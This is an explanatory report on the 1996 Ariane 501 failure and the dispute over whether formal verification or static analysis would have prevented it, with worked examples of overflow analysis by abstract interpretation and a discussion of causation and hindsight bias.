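# Would formal verification have prevented Ariane 501 and other classic integration accidents?

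## What happened on Ariane flight 501, and what does formal verification promise?

Ariane flight 501 was the maiden flight of Ariane 5, a launcher of the European Space Agency (ESA), which had delegated management of the programme to the French space agency, CNES. The rocket lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four Cluster satellites to study how the Sun and the Earth interact, and broke up about half a minute later. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, an analysis for the French computing institute INRIA, Le Lann (1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (some 370 million US dollars) and the delay to the programme at one year. The loss began with a single failed number conversion in software that had no purpose once the rocket was in the air.

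Engineers had reused that software from Ariane 4, where it worked. Flight 501 was therefore an integration accident, a loss in which components that passed their own checks fail in combination or in a new setting. It became a common example in arguments for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that, under stated assumptions, every behaviour of a program or a model of it meets a stated property. Computer scientists have disagreed since 1996 about whether such a proof would have saved the rocket.

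### From ignition to break-up

ESA and CNES appointed an independent Inquiry Board under Jacques-Louis Lions of the French Academy of Sciences, which started work on 13 June and reported on 19 July. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the launcher's disintegration back to the inertial reference system, or SRI after its French initials. An SRI measures the launcher's attitude and movement through space with laser gyroscopes and accelerometers, calculates angles and velocities on an internal computer, and sends them to the main on-board computer, which steers the rocket by swivelling its nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a back-up, and the on-board computer would switch to the back-up if the active unit failed.

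Before launch, an SRI has to find which way is down, using gravity, and which way is north, using the Earth's rotation. This calculation, called alignment, assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known place. In flight the results are worthless because the calculation treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

Ariane 4 still had a reason to keep the alignment function running. Its SRI entered flight mode 9 seconds before ignition. If alignment had stopped then, a countdown hold in the next few seconds would have forced the ground crew to repeat the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and they could have missed a short launch window. The designers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation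 and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Flight mode on Ariane 5 began 3 seconds before H0, the moment of the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came 7.5 seconds after H0, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice published two days after the launch. The alignment function was therefore due to run for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

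One of its results was horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depends on the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The software computed BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. BH could not pass that limit within the 40 seconds on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but it did on flight 501.

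The conversion failed with what the Board called an Operand Error, a run-time error (one that occurs while the program is executing). The programmers had written code to catch such errors in comparable conversions in the same part of the program. They left this one unprotected after analyzing seven variables at risk, with a target of 80% for the computer's workload in mind. The uncaught error therefore fell under a general rule in the system specification, which required the SRI to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the databus, storing the circumstances in memory and shutting down its processor.

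That rule makes sense for hardware. If a component in one box breaks at random, the same component in the other box is very probably still working, so the faulty unit should stop and let the other take over. The Board found that people throughout the Ariane programme habitually addressed only random failures. Software faults are not random in this way, and both SRIs were running the same code on measurements of the same flight. The back-up stopped 36.7 seconds after H0 and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, which left the on-board computer with no working unit to switch to.

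By then the active SRI was sending a diagnostic bit pattern instead of flight data. The on-board computer processed the pattern as flight data, calculated a large deviation that had not occurred, and ordered the booster nozzles, and slightly later the main engine nozzle, to correct it. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. It began to disintegrate 39 seconds after H0. The boosters separated from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. The alignment function would have stopped automatically eight seconds later.

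The evidence for this sequence is unusually good. Searchers recovered both SRIs, and investigators read the circumstances of the failure from the units' memory. Engineers then reproduced the failure on the ground by running the SRI software with flight 501's actual trajectory. Le Lann disagrees sharply with the Board's diagnosis but accepts its sequence of events unchanged.

### What the tests left out

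The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the SRI, but added that the supplier had only followed the specification it received, including the shutdown rule. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the SRI requirements, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

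The omission carried over into the tests. Engineers tested the SRI rigorously under environmental conditions harsher than those they expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through the countdown, timing and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. Such a test was possible on the ground, with a turntable imitating the launcher's rotation and a test rig feeding in simulated accelerometer signals that matched the predicted flight. The Board wrote that if the supplier or the customer had done this, "the failure mechanism would have been exposed."

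A further opportunity came at the Functional Simulation Facility, where the project ran a large number of closed-loop simulations, in which the simulated rocket responds to the commands of the real flight computer and the computer responds in turn to the rocket. These covered the planned trajectory, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. Many pieces of real equipment took part, but software models stood in for the two SRIs. The original plan had been to include the real units with artificial input signals. The project dropped it in 1992, for four reasons:

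- The SRIs should count as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics that produced the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors, on which the navigation software depended.
- Engineers could simulate failure modes only with a model.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the interface.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw "a definite risk" in assuming that qualification alone, or earlier service on Ariane 4, had validated the unit. It found that the failure "could have been detected" with the SRI in the loop, a slightly weaker finding than the one on the equipment test.

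The two omissions seem circular. Each level of Ariane's testing was meant to check what the previous level could not. The system tests left out the real SRI because the equipment tests had supposedly covered it, but the equipment tests did not cover the Ariane 5 flight because it was not in the specification. Stating the largest BH the software could handle might have broken the circle, because somebody could have compared that figure with the new trajectory. The Board thought such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, but the SRI's specification did not contain one.

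*Ariane-5*, an early 1997 account by De Dalmau and Gigou from ESA's Ariane department, adds an organisational reason. The programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item, so the software inside it appeared only in the hardware's functional specification. Nobody studied that software in the same detail, and its effects on other software in the vehicle were not well enough understood.

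The Board's fourteen recommendations do not include formal proof, but one comes close. The Board asked the project to review all flight software, identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values that the equipment supplies, and verify the range of values of any internal variable. A mathematical method can check a range of values, but finding an implicit assumption is a different kind of task.

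### What a proof covers

Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, list flight 501 in a table of costly software failures and describe it in one line as a conversion error from floating-point number to integer. That description makes the accident look well suited to formal verification. They begin their case for the method by noting that a program is a text, and that people often need to know what the text will do before a computer runs it. Tests cannot fully show this, because a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying a billion per second would take almost six centuries. A proof covers every value at once because it is derived from the program's text.

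There is some evidence that formal verification finds faults that other methods miss. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed, and another in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java, found by the team behind the verification tool KeY. They also quote a White House report on software security that describes formal methods as a way to "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes." Overflow is one such class. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* ranks proving that a program never overflows when converting floating point to integer as the least complex goal of verification, and says industry began paying attention to this problem after the loss of Ariane 5. Cousot (2008), a founder of the theory behind many modern analysers, put the flight first in a list of failures in lecture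 slides arguing that critical programs should be verified before anyone runs them.

A small example from Bernardi and colleagues shows what a proof involves. They write the same function in two programming languages, OCaml and Haskell. It computes the factorial of n, n × (n−1) × … × 1, by multiplying n by the factorial of n−1, down to 0, whose factorial is 1. The two programs are identical except for a detail of notation. For n = 30, the Haskell version returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304, which is wrong. The Haskell version uses integers that grow as needed, while OCaml's have 63 bits on a modern machine and wrap around without warning when a result does not fit.

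The OCaml program is correct for every n from 0 to 20, because the factorial of 20 fits in 63 bits and the factorial of 21 does not. This is easy to prove, and the proof will remain valid, but it doesn't cover a user's call with n = 30.

The methods discussed in the dispute over flight 501 reach such results in different ways. Static analysis automatically examines program code without running it. If an analyser finds a division by x and cannot rule out that x is zero, it reports a possible division by zero on that line. Model checking automatically explores all the states a model can reach, to test whether a stated property ever fails. For example, a model might have two SRIs, each either working or stopped, and the property that at least one is always working. The model has four states. If it allows only one unit to fail, the checker reaches three of them and finds that the property holds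 in each. If it allows a common fault to stop both, the checker reaches the fourth state and reports a violation. Le Lann observed that the designers of Ariane 5 had implicitly assumed that at most one SRI would fail, and a checker using a model with that assumption would have found no violation.

An analysis is sound if, under its assumptions, it misses no error of the kind it checks for. When a sound overflow analyser reports nothing about a program, no number in that program can overflow. Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, puts this as "no behavior is missed" and explains that to cover every possible behaviour, the analyser also considers some impossible ones. These produce false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur. A warning about the conversion of BH would have been a false alarm on Ariane 4, where the trajectory kept the value within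 its limit, but correct on Ariane 5, which ran the same line of code.

Some tools give up part of the guarantee to handle large programs. Bernardi and colleagues mention that researchers use the word "soundiness" for analyses that are sound except for certain well-defined gaps. They think the choice between full and partial soundness should depend on the use, since a graphical interface is less critical than the software that steers a car. For flight 501, only fully sound analysis matters much, because the claim that verification would have prevented the accident depends on using a method that could not have missed the fault.

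Strict or not, a proof always has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". The classic notation, which goes back to the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, makes the condition visible:

{p} S {q}

Here S is a program, p is a precondition and q a postcondition. The formula states that whenever S starts in a state that satisfies p and comes to an end, the final state satisfies q. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018), a paper on the control of physical systems by computers, points out what such formulas are good for in practice: they let somebody who does not know the inside of S connect it correctly to other programs. If S guarantees r, and the next program T requires r′, the two fit together provided that r implies r′:

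{p} S {r} and {r′} T {q} and r ⇒ r′ together give {p} S; T {q}

In the SRI, T would be the conversion of BH, q the statement that the conversion succeeds, and r′ the requirement that BH lie between −32,768 and 32,767. S would be the calculation that produces BH, and its precondition p would have to include some limit on the launcher's horizontal velocity. If p describes the Ariane 4 trajectory, the step from r to r′ is valid and the proof is correct. If p describes the Ariane 5 trajectory, the step fails, and whoever attempts the proof learns that the conversion can overflow. The mathematics is no harder for Ariane 5, but the proof needs the right trajectory in p, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification.

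Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, asked whether a programming language with such conditions built in would have avoided the crash, and answered "probably yes". Advocates of static analysis and proof have made the same claim for their own tools. Le Lann had already argued the opposite in December 1996. He held that the software contained no error with respect to its specification, and that the real faults lay in the capture of Ariane 5's requirements and environment and in the design and dimensioning of its computing system. In his view, system engineers should settle these matters before anyone writes code.

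## What must be true for "verification would have prevented it" to hold?

Jézéquel and Meyer answered "probably yes" to whether a language with built-in conditions would have avoided the crash. Much of the evidence in the dispute supports a weaker claim. A method *could* have found the fault if running it on the SRI's code with suitable inputs reports the conversion of BH. It *would* have found the fault if the Ariane engineers, with their information, budget and schedule, would have got that report. It would have *prevented* the loss if, in addition, people would have acted on the report and their action would have kept the rocket flying.

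The claim that verification "could" have caught the bug is easy to support. Miné lists "Ariane 5 bug detected by Polyspace", a commercial static analyser, among the things static analysis can do. But that detection came after the rocket was lost, so it is evidence about the analyser and the code, not about whether the SRI's supplier would have used such a tool, or how. Meyer made a similar point in an online discussion of his article. He wrote that once somebody has discovered a bug, one can usually think of many methods that "could" have found it, and he included his own alongside code reviews and more testing. His co-author Jézéquel replied to a critic that their article was much less ambitious than the critic had supposed.

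The distinction matters most when people use accidents to argue for spending money on verification, because the cost of a failure counts in full as a benefit of verification only if verification would have prevented the failure. In *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue that the costs of major software failures over 40 years justify formal verification. They also cite industrial successes, so their case does not rest on the accidents alone.

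### Six conditions

For that strongest claim to hold, six things must be true together. The list is this report's own device, not an established test.

1. A usable method existed in time. It had to cope with real flight code while the project could still change the software. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), a team from INRIA received its commission to build an analyser for this kind of bug after the explosion.
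2. The team applied it to the right component. The project regarded the SRI as proven equipment, and engineers with limited time are likely to examine new parts first.
3. The property that failed was among those the team checked. A proof that the software calculates BH correctly does not establish that BH fits into 16 bits.
4. The environment assumption was right, or the team left it open. An environment assumption is a statement about the world, or about other components, on which a proof depends. Here it is the trajectory. A sound analysis that leaves it open, with no limit on velocity, must warn about BH just as one for Ariane 5 must.
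5. Somebody read the warning and believed it.
6. The remedy would have averted the loss.

Flight 501 largely meets the last condition. BH had no use in flight, so a few lines of code replacing an excessive value with the largest permitted one would have kept the SRI running. The case meets the other conditions less well, and some of them conflict. Leaving the trajectory open is the safe choice for condition 4, but the analyser then also warns about every other number that could overflow only on an impossible flight, which makes condition 5 harder to meet. *ASTRÉE*, Mauborgne's slides on an analyser for flight-control software, reports that when Airbus evaluated the available tools, one of its constraints was that it could not investigate too many false alarms.

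Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) splits up a similar claim, Jézéquel and Meyer's argument that a review team would have noticed the violated condition. It lists the events that all had to occur. The programmers had to write the condition and get it right. The reviewers had to have the right expertise and the flight data, read the code, and examine this condition properly among many others.

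Even the first of these is less certain than it looks. In the version of the article that Garlington quoted, the sample condition applies to a routine that takes BH as an integer. The failure on flight 501 occurred while producing that integer, so the program would have stopped before it reached the check. Another printing of the article makes BH a floating-point number, which removes the objection. Still, two experts who knew what had gone wrong published at least one version of the remedy that would have missed it.

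### Strong links, weak chain

Suppose that each of the six conditions is quite likely. Let p₁ be the probability that the first holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given that the first does, and so on. The probability that all six hold is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each condition has a probability of 0.8, an invented value, then P is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Somebody who finds every condition plausible should therefore think that the whole story is probably false. At 0.9 each, P is about 0.53, and P reaches 0.8 only when each condition is at about 0.96. One unlikely condition can lower P even more, since five conditions at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give about 0.15. For flight 501, the obvious candidate for the unlikely condition is condition 4, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's requirements.

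Each probability in the calculation already takes the earlier conditions as given, so the conditions need not be independent. But the calculation assumes only one route to prevention, and a method can work by several. Jézéquel and Meyer had two in mind: reviewers could read the conditions stated in the code, and the computer could check them during testing. If each route had a 0.26 chance of success and the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.46. Garlington's objections suggest that they were not independent, because both the reviewers and the tests lacked the Ariane 5 trajectory. A second route adds little when the same omission blocks both, for much the same reason that a second SRI added nothing on flight 501.

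### The "but for" test

Something is usually considered a cause of an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Hume in the eighteenth century, and David Lewis gave it a modern logical form in 1973.

A missing verification step may well pass this test, but so do many other things. Peter Ladkin, who ran a research group on networks and distributed systems at the University of Bielefeld (1998), pointed this out while reconstructing Garlington's argument. Accidents usually have many necessary causal factors, he wrote, and the removal of any one of them would have prevented the accident. He added that the US Air Force defines "cause" in this way. Flight 501 would probably have survived if any of the following had been different:

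- The alignment function stopped at lift-off.
- The programmers protected the conversion of BH.
- The specification told the SRI to keep sending its best data after a software exception.
- The back-up SRI ran different software.
- The SRI's requirements included the Ariane 5 trajectory.
- Engineers tested a real SRI on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

The test gives all of these factors the same status, so it cannot show which was the most reasonable to ask for in advance, which was cheapest, or which would also prevent the next accident. People can therefore pick the factor that matches their own field. Meyer called reuse without a contract the direct cause of the failure, while Robert Baber, who writes on preconditions in programming, said it was lack of attention to preconditions. Ladkin objected that accident investigators would normally call the faulty guidance computations the direct cause.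 Those resulted from the halt of the SRIs, which resulted from the unhandled error, which had its own causes. He also pointed out that the Ariane 4 programmers had considered a range check for BH and rejected it for stated reasons, so it is unclear what Baber's advice would have changed.

Advocates of a method therefore have to compare it with the alternatives. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a page by Ladkin's group, argues that an explicit inspection of unhandled errors, among other measures, would have caught the problem, so Jézéquel and Meyer had to show that their approach exposes such mistakes more reliably. Garlington offered a strong alternative, an integrated system test, which would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. Ladkin still thought the programming language was partly to blame.

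Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, identifies another necessary factor from a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board. He reports that the step that overflowed probably dated from an older Ariane 4 unit with mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers replaced that unit with one based on laser gyroscopes, they wrote new software but kept the old requirement, although the step made little sense for the new hardware. If they had dropped it, there would have been no conversion to fail. An overflow analysis could have shown that the number might not fit, but not that it was unnecessary.

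The "but for" test can also miss causes. Suppose a second unprotected variable had been about to overflow half a second after BH. Protecting either variable alone would not have saved the rocket, so the test, applied to each overflow separately, would count neither as a cause. Philosophers have long known about such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind. Under condition 6, engineers who fix the fault an analyser reports prevent the loss only if no other fault would still cause it.

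### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin's group had a method for handling many causes at once, called Why-Because Analysis, which RVS describes as mainly a tool for investigating transport accidents. The analyst starts from the event that did the damage, looks for its immediate causal factors, then looks for the causes of those, and so on. Each proposed link has to pass the Counterfactual Test: if the potential factor had not occurred, could the effect have occurred? The result is a graph with no cycles, in which the nodes are factors and the arrows are cause-effect relations.

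A simplified causal graph of flight 501 would make it hard to mistake one factor for the whole explanation. "The on-board computer had no flight data" would have an arrow from each SRI's shutdown. Each shutdown would have arrows from the failed conversion and from the rule that required the unit to stop. The failed conversion would have arrows from the missing protection, from the alignment function that was still running, and from a value of BH above 32,767, which would have an arrow from the new trajectory.

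Analysts can use a formal proof procedure to check whether the graph is correct and relatively complete, though most users do not feel the need for it. The completeness is relative because the analyst decides how much detail to include. Karsten Loer drew a graph of flight 501 from the events in the Board's report, and RVS finds that it supports Le Lann's view that the accident was a failure of systems engineering. That is some support, but the graph depends on which facts the Board chose to include.

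A correct graph also does not rank the remedies. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter in a book on analysing failures in high-technology systems, treats ranking as a separate step. It first uses counterfactual reasoning to distinguish causal factors from context, then uses further methods to identify the root causes that threaten future safety.

### Hindsight bias

All of these judgements come from people who know how the flight ended. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

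In the first experiment, students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups read an extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the description. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% for those given no outcome and 57.2% for those who had read that the British won. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the estimate for that outcome, from 21.3% to 38.4%.

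Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four different events and testing four reported outcomes each time, for a total of 24 comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The students also judged the evidence differently. One sentence in the war passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

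The second experiment is closer to the problem of flight 501. Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than the 10.8 points for students who had not tried to ignore it. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for that outcome.

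Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and an effect of only 0.12 after pooling all comparisons. The other reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. The size of the effect in short vignettes is therefore uncertain. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews a wide range of laboratory and real-world settings and names safety engineering among the fields where the bias causes trouble. It reports that warning people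 about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

An analyst studying the SRI today already knows which component and which line failed, what kind of error occurred and which input triggered it. The analyst therefore meets four of the six conditions before starting, by picking the right component, checking for overflow, supplying the Ariane 5 trajectory and believing the warning. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues as saying that knowing the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear" to reviewers in this position. Before the flight, the project team had seven variables at risk, a workload target for the computer, a unit with a good record and an agreement that the new trajectory did not belong in the requirements. Garlington doubted that a reviewer with a long list of conditions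 to check would have spent much time questioning that agreement, and noted that the reviewer might have been the person who made it.

Sceptics also know the outcome. Having read that the partners left out the trajectory, they may find it obvious that every method would have failed, but an engineer with an unexplained warning might have asked for the flight data. Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust confident answers on both sides. A better test is to apply a method before anybody knows what will go wrong. Researchers seem to have done this only once for this claim.

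## Could a static analyser have flagged the Ariane conversion?

An overflow analyser works on program code, so it helps to see the statement that failed. Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on abstract interpretation, prints it in Ada, the language of the SRI software. Its core, with BH written in place of the longer expression that fetches the variable, is:

```
T_ENTIER_16S ((1.0/C_M_LSB_BH) * BH)
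```

Most of the names are abbreviated French, and they suggest how to read the statement from the inside out. In the full statement, the BH shown here is `G_M_INFO_DERIVE(T_ALG.E_BH)`, which supplies the current value as a 64-bit floating-point number. The program divides this value by `C_M_LSB_BH`, apparently the amount of BH that one unit of the integer represents. `T_ENTIER_16S` then converts the result to a signed 16-bit integer (*entier* is French for integer), the step that failed. Finally, `UC_16S_EN_16NS` seems only to reinterpret the same 16 bits as an unsigned number.

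To decide whether the conversion can fail, an analyser needs the range of BH at this point. The conversion is safe if BH divided by `C_M_LSB_BH` always lies between −32,768 and 32,767. The statement doesn't enforce these limits, so the analyser has to derive BH's range from the rest of the program and, ultimately, from the program's inputs.

### Computing with sets of values

Abstract interpretation is a theory of sound static analysis that computes with sets of possible values instead of single values. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents each possible execution of a program as a curve of the program's variables over time, and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. For the SRI, one could plot BH against time, with the zone starting at the 16-bit limit. The curves of Ariane 4 flights stay below the zone, and the curve of flight 501 enters it about 37 seconds after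 H0.

No computer program can work out every possible execution of every other program. This mathematical result, known as undecidability, holds however fast the computer is. Testing follows only some executions and can miss one that leads to an error. An abstract interpreter instead computes a set of program states that is certain to include every state the program can reach, along with some it cannot. If the set contains no error states, the program is proved free of those errors. If it does contain one, there may be a real error, or the set may be too large. In Miné's summary, such a tool reports either that the program is definitely safe or "I don't know".

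With the simplest regions, intervals, the analyser stores only the smallest and largest value each variable may have and runs the program on these pairs. If a lies in [2, 5] and b lies in [−1, 3], then a + b lies in [1, 8], because the lower ends add up to the smallest possible sum and the upper ends to the largest. Multiplying an interval by a positive constant multiplies both ends by that constant.

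When a program branches, the analyser follows both branches and joins the results where they meet. The join of two intervals runs from the smaller lower end to the larger upper end. If one branch sets y to 10 and the other sets it to −10, the joined interval for y is [−10, 10]. If the program later divides by y, the analyser warns about a division by zero, although y is never zero. The analyser can avoid this false alarm by analysing the rest of the program separately for each branch. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues call this technique trace partitioning in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*. Astrée, the analyser for flight-control software, uses it only in places for efficiency, since ten branches in a row would already give 1,024 separate cases.

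### Loops and widening

Loops are harder, because an analyser cannot in general tell how often a loop will run. Bertrane and colleagues work through a small one, in which x starts at 1 and grows by 2 for as long as it is below 100. The analyser looks for an interval that holds each time the body of the loop begins:

1. At the start, x lies in [1, 1].
2. One pass adds 2, which gives [3, 3]. The join with the starting value is [1, 3].
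3. The upper end has grown. The analyser does not wait to see how far it will go and moves it straight to infinity, which gives [1, +∞). This jump is called widening.
4. Another pass changes nothing, so the interval holds however often the loop runs.
5. The analyser now applies the loop's own test. Only values below 100 enter the body, so the interval shrinks to [1, 99]. This correction is called narrowing.

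Following the loop round by round, through [1, 3], [1, 5] and so on, would have given the same answer. But control software typically repeats one main loop for as long as the vehicle operates, so without widening the analysis might never end. Widening keeps the analysis sound because the new interval always contains the old one.

The interval [1, 99] contains 50, although x is always odd, so the analyser would raise a false alarm if the loop body divided by x − 50. Bertrane and colleagues describe how analysers combine several kinds of region. Adding a component that records that x is odd would remove this false alarm.

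Practical tools also try a series of thresholds, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, before jumping to infinity, and keep the first that holds. For example, a loop might repeatedly replace x with 0.9x plus an input between 0 and 30. The threshold of 100 fails, because 0.9 × 100 + 30 is 120. The threshold of 1,000 holds, because 0.9 × 1,000 + 30 is 930. This bound is well above the true limit of 300, but it is enough to exclude a 16-bit overflow. Thresholds do not help with a variable that only adds up its inputs and never shrinks, because every threshold fails and the interval still ends at infinity.

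### Why sound tools raise false alarms

A sound analyser must cover every execution that can happen and may also include some that cannot, so it cannot avoid false alarms altogether. Cousot points out that a region with no missed errors and no false alarms exists mathematically, but that no computer can calculate it for every program.

Static analysers can raise many false alarms. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page by the tool's makers at the École Normale Supérieure, calculates that one false alarm per 100 operations means 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) estimate that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to check by hand. They specialised the analyser for one family of programs, which reduced the false alarms on its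 main program from 1,200 to 11.

### One program, three ranges

A toy program shows how the result for a conversion depends on what the analyser receives. It is not the SRI's code, and all its numbers are invented except the 16-bit limit:

```
total := 0
step  := 0
while step < 400 loop
    read v
    total := total + v
    step  := step + 1
end loop
output := total as a signed 16-bit integer
```

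The variable v stands for a measurement that grows with the rocket's horizontal velocity, and total stands for BH. The 400 steps could represent the 40 seconds of alignment in flight, at ten steps per second. The maximum value of v is 30 in the Ariane 4 version and 150 in the Ariane 5 version, matching the factor of five that the Inquiry Board reported for horizontal velocity.

If nobody supplies a range for v, the analyser can still use the capacity of the hardware register from which the program reads v. If the register is 16-bit, v lies in [−32,768, 32,767]. After one pass, total has grown from [0, 0] to that interval. Both ends have moved, so widening takes total to (−∞, +∞), and the analyser raises an alarm at the conversion.

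An engineer who knows Ariane 4 tells the analyser that v lies in [0, 30] at each step. With plain widening, the analyser still raises a false alarm. After one pass, total lies in [0, 30], and because the upper bound has grown, the analyser moves it to infinity. Narrowing cannot restore a finite bound because the loop's test limits step, not total.

The engineer can get a better result by having the analyser treat each pass separately, which Blanchet and colleagues call loop unrolling. The engineer chooses how many passes to unroll, and more passes make the analysis slower but more precise. After k passes total lies in [0, 30k], and after 400 it lies in [0, 12,000]. This is below 32,767, so the analyser reports nothing, which proves that total cannot exceed the limit. Even if v takes only whole numbers, the proof covers more than 10⁵⁹⁶ possible sequences of inputs, far more than anybody could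 test.

The engineer now changes only the per-step range, to Ariane 5's [0, 150]. The upper bound on total passes the 16-bit limit at step 219, where it reaches 32,850. After 400 steps total lies in [0, 60,000], and the analyser raises an alarm.

| Range supplied for v | Computed range of total | Result at the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| None (register capacity only) | Unlimited | Alarm |
| 0 to 30, as on Ariane 4 | 0 to 12,000 | Proved safe |
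| 0 to 150, as on Ariane 5 | 0 to 60,000 | Alarm |

The tool is sound and the code is the same in all three cases, but the result depends on one line of information about the rocket, which the engineer supplies. The tool flags the conversion if that line gives the Ariane 5 range or is left out, and clears it if the line gives the Ariane 4 range. The Ariane 4 proof stays correct after the launcher changes, but it covers only inputs of at most 30.

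This dependence is normal for such tools. Blanchet and colleagues gave their analyser ranges for a few hardware registers and a maximum running time, which correspond to the 30 or 150 and the 400 in the example. Bertrane and colleagues note that the user may have to supply the ranges of inputs set by the environment, and that an analysis is sound only with respect to its chosen assumptions. They made the second point about assumptions concerning the computer, such as the size of its integers, but it also holds for assumptions about a trajectory.

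École Normale Supérieure gives missing hypotheses about the execution environment as an example of what causes false alarms in Astrée, so forgetting to supply a range leads to too many alarms. Supplying a range that is too narrow is more dangerous, because it leads to too few alarms and no sign that anything is wrong. Reusing an old Ariane 4 analysis for flight 501 would have been this second mistake.

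Leaving the range open seems safe, and there is an engineering argument for doing so. Bertrane and colleagues hold that well-designed software should be defensive, with protections that let it accept any value a register can hold, because sensors can fail. By this standard the unprotected conversion was a defect on Ariane 4 too, and an analysis without a range is right to flag it. The Ariane team could have cited its workload target as a reason to leave the conversion unprotected. It had also already listed BH by hand as a variable at risk, so it would have learned little from an alarm raised without a trajectory.

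Even a correct alarm has a narrow content. When Astrée finds a possible overflow, it reports the operation and continues on the worst-case assumption that the result may be any value of the right type. On the SRI the overflow instead caused an exception, and the specification's general rule then shut down both units. An overflow analysis does not examine whether that rule makes sense. (Astrée also reads C, not Ada, and its development began in 2001, so it serves here only as an example of the method.)

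### What intervals leave out

Before unrolling, the analyser raised a false alarm in the Ariane 4 case because intervals describe each variable separately, without recording how variables relate. Widening and narrowing correctly establish that step ends at 400, but intervals cannot express that total is never more than 30 times step.

A more expressive kind of region can hold that fact. Polyhedra are regions bounded by linear inequalities over several variables at once. At the start, total and step are both 0. After one pass, step is 1 and total is at most 30. The smallest polyhedron around both situations satisfies

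total ≤ 30 × step

and another pass preserves this inequality, because it adds at most 30 on the left and exactly 30 on the right. Widening drops the limit on step, which has changed, and keeps the inequality, which has not. When the loop ends with step at 400, total is at most 12,000. The analyser has proved the conversion safe without unrolling anything.

However, according to Miné, the computation needed for polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of variables, while for intervals it grows linearly. For octagons it grows cubically, but they hold only constraints on sums and differences of two variables, so they cannot express a factor of 30. Astrée's designers left polyhedra out because they needed too much computation. Blanchet and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of the same problem, counters that rise by at most 1 per clock cycle, by tracking the difference between each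 variable and the clock. If a counter can never exceed the clock, it cannot exceed the number of cycles in the longest possible operation. This does not work directly for the variable total, which can rise by 30 per cycle.

Interval analysis can even ignore the fact that two occurrences of a variable have the same value. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of X − 0.2X, where X lies in [0, 1]. An analyser that treats the two occurrences as unrelated subtracts [0, 0.2] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.2, 1]. If it first simplifies the expression to 0.8X, it gets the true range, [0, 0.8].

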